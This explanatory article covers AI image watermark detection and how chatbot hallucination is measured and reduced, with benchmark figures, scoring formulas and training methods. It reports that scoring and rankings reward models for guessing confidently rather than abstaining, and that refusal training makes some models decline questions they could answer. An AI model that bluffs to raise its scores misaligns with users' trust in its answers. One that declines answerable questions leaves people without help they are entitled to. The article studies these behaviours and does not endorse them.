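NewsGuard's tests show the difference between reading a watermark and judging a picture. Gemini missed most of the unmarked Sora videos, but it recognised all five pictures from Google's own Nano Banana Pro, even after the testers had removed the visible watermark. It probably detected the SynthID watermark, because Google told NewsGuard that it had announced checks only for its own content. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that users can upload a picture to the app and ask whether Google's AI made or edited it. Nano Banana also puts SynthID in its pictures, so this check might have exposed the picture of Elizaldy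 Co.

Finding such a mark is good evidence of where a picture came from, since pictures from other sources normally wouldn't contain it. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence. Social media sites often remove metadata from uploaded files, and taking a screenshot or changing the file format can destroy it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). SynthID survives many of these changes but carries less information. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, warns that internet users have built tools that they claim can remove it. Someone can also run an open image model that never adds a mark. OpenAI's checker therefore treats the absence of a mark as inconclusive.

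Checking whether a picture is AI-generated has become easier as companies share the same watermark. OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its pictures in May 2026. In July, Google announced that it would sign the European Union's code on labelling AI-generated content (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). In October, it opened its SynthID Detector to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). OpenAI's own public checker finds only marks from OpenAI's tools.

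Wider use of marks could mislead people into treating "made with AI" as a synonym for "false". A newspaper might use Gemini to brighten a real photograph, which would then carry Google's mark even though the scene is genuine. Some cameras also sign their pictures, but the signature is valid even if the photographer staged the scene. A mark on the picture of protesters at the Eiffel Tower could have shown which company's tool made the picture. Readers would still have needed reports or photographs from people who were at the tower to find out whether anyone had protested there.

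## How far can false answers be reduced, and at what cost?

A watermark can show which company's tool made a picture, but nothing comparable can show whether a chatbot's answer is true. Developers therefore have to get models to give fewer false answers. A model that refused every question would give no false answers, so a useful test has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

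### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models get no documents or search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

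One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A second language model grades the answers. It marks 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and a reply that the tested model isn't certain as not attempted.

If a model gives c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and abstains on a questions, its three figures are

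accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a),

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model got about 12 questions in 100 wrong. It abstained or gave a partial answer on about nine others. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, which is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Because Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

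A hallucination rate of 57% therefore doesn't mean that 57% of the model's answers are false. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every 100, one on which it now abstains, it would get 80 right and 12 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise to 60%, although it would give no more wrong answers than before.

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. Fable 5.2 holds the top three net scores at different settings, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore scored no higher than 64, so it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives at least 13 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 8 to 11 more wrong ones.

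LFM3-1.7B, a model with about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Such a small model can't store many facts, so its rate is presumably low because it declines most questions. A model that answered five questions in 100 correctly and five incorrectly, and declined the rest, would have a rate of about 5% and be almost useless.

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of the 36 models in Jackson and colleagues' paper had a net score above zero. A model that refused every question, which would score zero, would have come fourth. The shares of wrong answers and some of the net scores in the table are calculated from the published figures using the formulas above.

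| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) | original | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (November 2025) | original | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | original | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | original | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (current) | new | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

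The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. The new set has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it, so the table probably understates the progress since 2025.

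### Teaching models more facts

The simplest way to reduce wrong answers is for the model to learn more right ones, from more training text or with more parameters to store them. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 36% on a test, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67% on the same test ten months later. Wrong answers fell much less, from 31% to 24%, because the newer model guessed more often when it lacked the answer. At the older model's hallucination rate of 48%, Fable 5.1 would have answered only about 16% of the questions wrongly.

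Claude Fable 5, announced in June 2026, showed the same pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the model's record score to its accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate. The system passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8, so the score doesn't reflect Claude Fable 5 alone.

More knowledge usually requires a larger model, which costs more to train and run. Larger models tend to be more accurate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), but they aren't always more reliable. In the benchmark's launch results, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Extra training text also can't include a drug dose that changes after training ends.

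### Training models to abstain

Developers can teach a model to abstain by asking it each training question several times, then training it to say "I don't know" to those it usually gets wrong. They can also use reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule.

OpenAI published figures for two of its models when it summarized that work in September 2025. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. It gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, and its accuracy was only two points lower. If o4-mini had abstained on half of the questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen to 12%, so GPT-5-mini seems to have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. But OpenAI changed much else between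 the two models, so training to abstain may not explain the whole difference.

Google's models have changed even more. In the launch results for AA-Omniscience, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, which puts it at roughly 80% or higher. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4%. Google must have changed how readily its models answer, although the scores don't show how. Greater knowledge can't explain the drop, because the rate covers only questions the model failed to get right, and the new question set is unlikely to explain so large a change.

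Refusal training reduces false answers, but it also makes models decline questions they could have answered. Llama 3 8B did this in nearly three cases in ten after Cheang and colleagues' refusal training. A model with a better internal signal of its own errors would decline fewer of these questions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Abstaining removes a doubtful answer altogether, but a user may prefer a doubtful answer with an honest warning. Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed a reward for this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

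R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness. The second, known as the Brier score, penalizes the distance between the stated confidence and the result.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, its average reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9²), or −0.27. If it states 30%, its average reward is 0.09. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns the highest average reward, p², by stating confidence p. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

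Not every penalty has that last property. Another common one, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, also encourages honest confidence, but it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a plausible one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The model's expected calibration error was 0.37 with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy stayed about the same. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

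This remedy reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't remove false answers. A model that guessed a birthday and stated a confidence of 1/365 would receive almost no penalty, so either the user has to see and consider the stated confidence, or the developer has to choose a level below which the program withholds the answer. The method also needs training questions with known answers, so it can't directly teach a model how confident to be in, say, its reading of a patient's vague description.

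### Searching and checking

Another approach is retrieval, which gives the model the missing fact. OpenAI measured its effect when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, using tests that split long answers into separate claims and check each one. In one of them, FActScore, models write biographies. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, 24.2% of o3's claims on FActScore were false, compared with 3.7% for GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, where the models could retrieve information from the web, the figures were 5.7% and 1.0%.

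Search therefore removed roughly three quarters of the errors in both models. On the other two tests, which ask about concepts and objects, only 1.1% and 1.4% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were wrong without browsing, and 0.7% and 0.8% with it. These figures are more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

Searching takes time and money, and it exposes the model to whatever is on the web, as happened with the invented eye condition bixonimania. Choosing the right search terms also requires some prior knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which usually stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

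Developers can also have a program check a draft before the user sees it. Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta tested one version of this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). They had Llama 65B write a biography, list questions that would test its claims, answer those questions separately without access to the draft, and then revise the text. They withheld the draft because a model with access to it may repeat its mistakes.

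The share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. On average, unsupported facts therefore fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, and supported ones from about 9.3 to 8.8. That is a good trade-off for most readers, but it requires several extra runs of the model for every answer, and more than a quarter of the facts in the revised biographies were still unsupported. A model that simply answers twice and abstains when its answers disagree, as in Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, can lose more right answers.

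A checker can also raise false alarms. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis uses one model to list possible false statements in a document and a second to try to dismiss each one, and counts only those that the second model does not dismiss. Both models compare the document with the case files but not with case law or statutes, so the check would miss a misstatement of the law.

### What remains in long conversations

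Most of these figures come from single questions, often about well-documented subjects. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on harder questions, in longer conversations. The researchers wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. One opening question is whether a court should admit a witness's proposed testimony that a mechanic, on trial for assaulting a nurse, had planned to be 1,000 miles away.

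Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge extracts the claims from the answers, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. This includes true statements with the wrong source, so the results overstate how much of the models' writing was false. For programming, the judge flags a whole response if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the data library pandas.

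Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

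Fan and colleagues dispute the common belief that web search solves the problem, and their results support them. With search, the better model still had an average failure rate of 30.2%, and search made no improvement for GPT-5.2-thinking in law or for Opus 4.5 in programming. The highest rates, which were measured without search, matter less because chatbots can now usually search the web. The rate of 85.6% for medical guidelines, for example, mostly shows that a model can't cite documents accurately from memory, which few people need it to do.

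Search mainly reduced reference errors. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share that the source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because Claude cited more encyclopaedias and GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Some of the remaining errors could therefore disappear once models can read the documents they cite.

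Earlier mistakes also affect later answers. In the three areas that required citations, the error rate rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. In programming, the error rate fell because the follow-up questions were narrower.

More reasoning gave mixed results. In law, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every setting. Models that reason longer tend to write longer answers with more claims, and each claim can be wrong.

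Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check just over 120 claims this thoroughly. The automated judge did the same work for about a third of the cost of OpenAI's search agent. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched the students' agreed verdicts 87.9% of the time, while the students had agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases. If a developer used such a judge to screen answers before users saw them, it would still misclassify about one claim in eight by the students' standard.

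Fan and colleagues also gave models short questions about works of art and research papers, some obscure and some invented. The models often declined to answer about the invented ones but guessed about the obscure ones. An obscure title may appear in the training text just enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one doesn't appear at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers was a similar error. A model that declines every invented title can therefore still be unreliable about obscure real ones.

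In OpenAI's tests, which mostly covered well-documented subjects, about 1% to 4% of the claims made by versions of GPT-5 were false. Other versions had a hallucination rate of 65% in *HalluHard*, which averages the share of claims without adequate support and the share of programming answers with invented code. The rate of 81% in AA-Omniscience is the share of wrong answers among questions that the model didn't get right. None of these figures is an estimate of how often an ordinary user will receive a false answer. *HalluHard* also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so its results don't cover those models.

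### How often a model should answer

Whether Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. AA-Omniscience takes off one point for an error, so answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident. At that penalty, Fable 5.2 scores higher. If each error took off three points, as in Kalai and colleagues' example with a 75% confidence threshold, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12, or 43. Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher than that if it answered about half of the questions correctly. The comparison is rough, because both models might abstain more if their instructions stated the higher penalty.

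Anthropic's models began to answer more often during 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions. Compared with Fable 5, its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and its hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. These rates work out to about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, which left the net score unchanged. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than its predecessor, but it also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

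A programmer might welcome a model that answers even when it is unsure, because the answer may work and running the code is a quick way to check. A nurse who asks for a dose has no such quick test, and is better off with a model that declines when unsure. Developers who sell the same model to both have to choose a default confidence threshold for answering somewhere in between, and those who earn most from programming have reason to set it lower.

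Rankings give developers another reason to favour answering over abstaining. Artificial Analysis' main index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 5% to avoiding hallucinations, and another 10% to HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions on which a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. The index is an improvement on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, but a model can still gain from guessing on part of it.

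Search lets a model abstain with less loss of usefulness, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer instead of refusing. However, a model that is confident in a wrong answer may not search at all. Jackson and colleagues suggest that search may especially suit models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have relatively little knowledge but guess relatively rarely.

### Why fewer errors need not refute indifference

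If the statistical view is right, models should guess less when developers stop rewarding guesses. The fall in Google's hallucination rate and the difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini fit this prediction, although neither Google nor OpenAI ran a controlled experiment in which only the reward changed. GPT-5-mini's selective abstention and Grok 4's response to a stated penalty are also hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a model responds to truth.

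However, people who base the indifference view on a model's aims can accept all these results. The bluffing student described by Hicks, Humphries and Slater might stop bluffing if wrong answers lost marks, but would still care only about marks and would start bluffing again if the penalty disappeared. A model that abstains because abstaining scored well in training could likewise be indifferent to truth, however low its error rate.

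This defence fits badly with Hicks and colleagues' own theory of aims. On that theory, penalising false answers, like rewarding correct ones, should give a model some aim of getting things right, at least on the kinds of question used in training.
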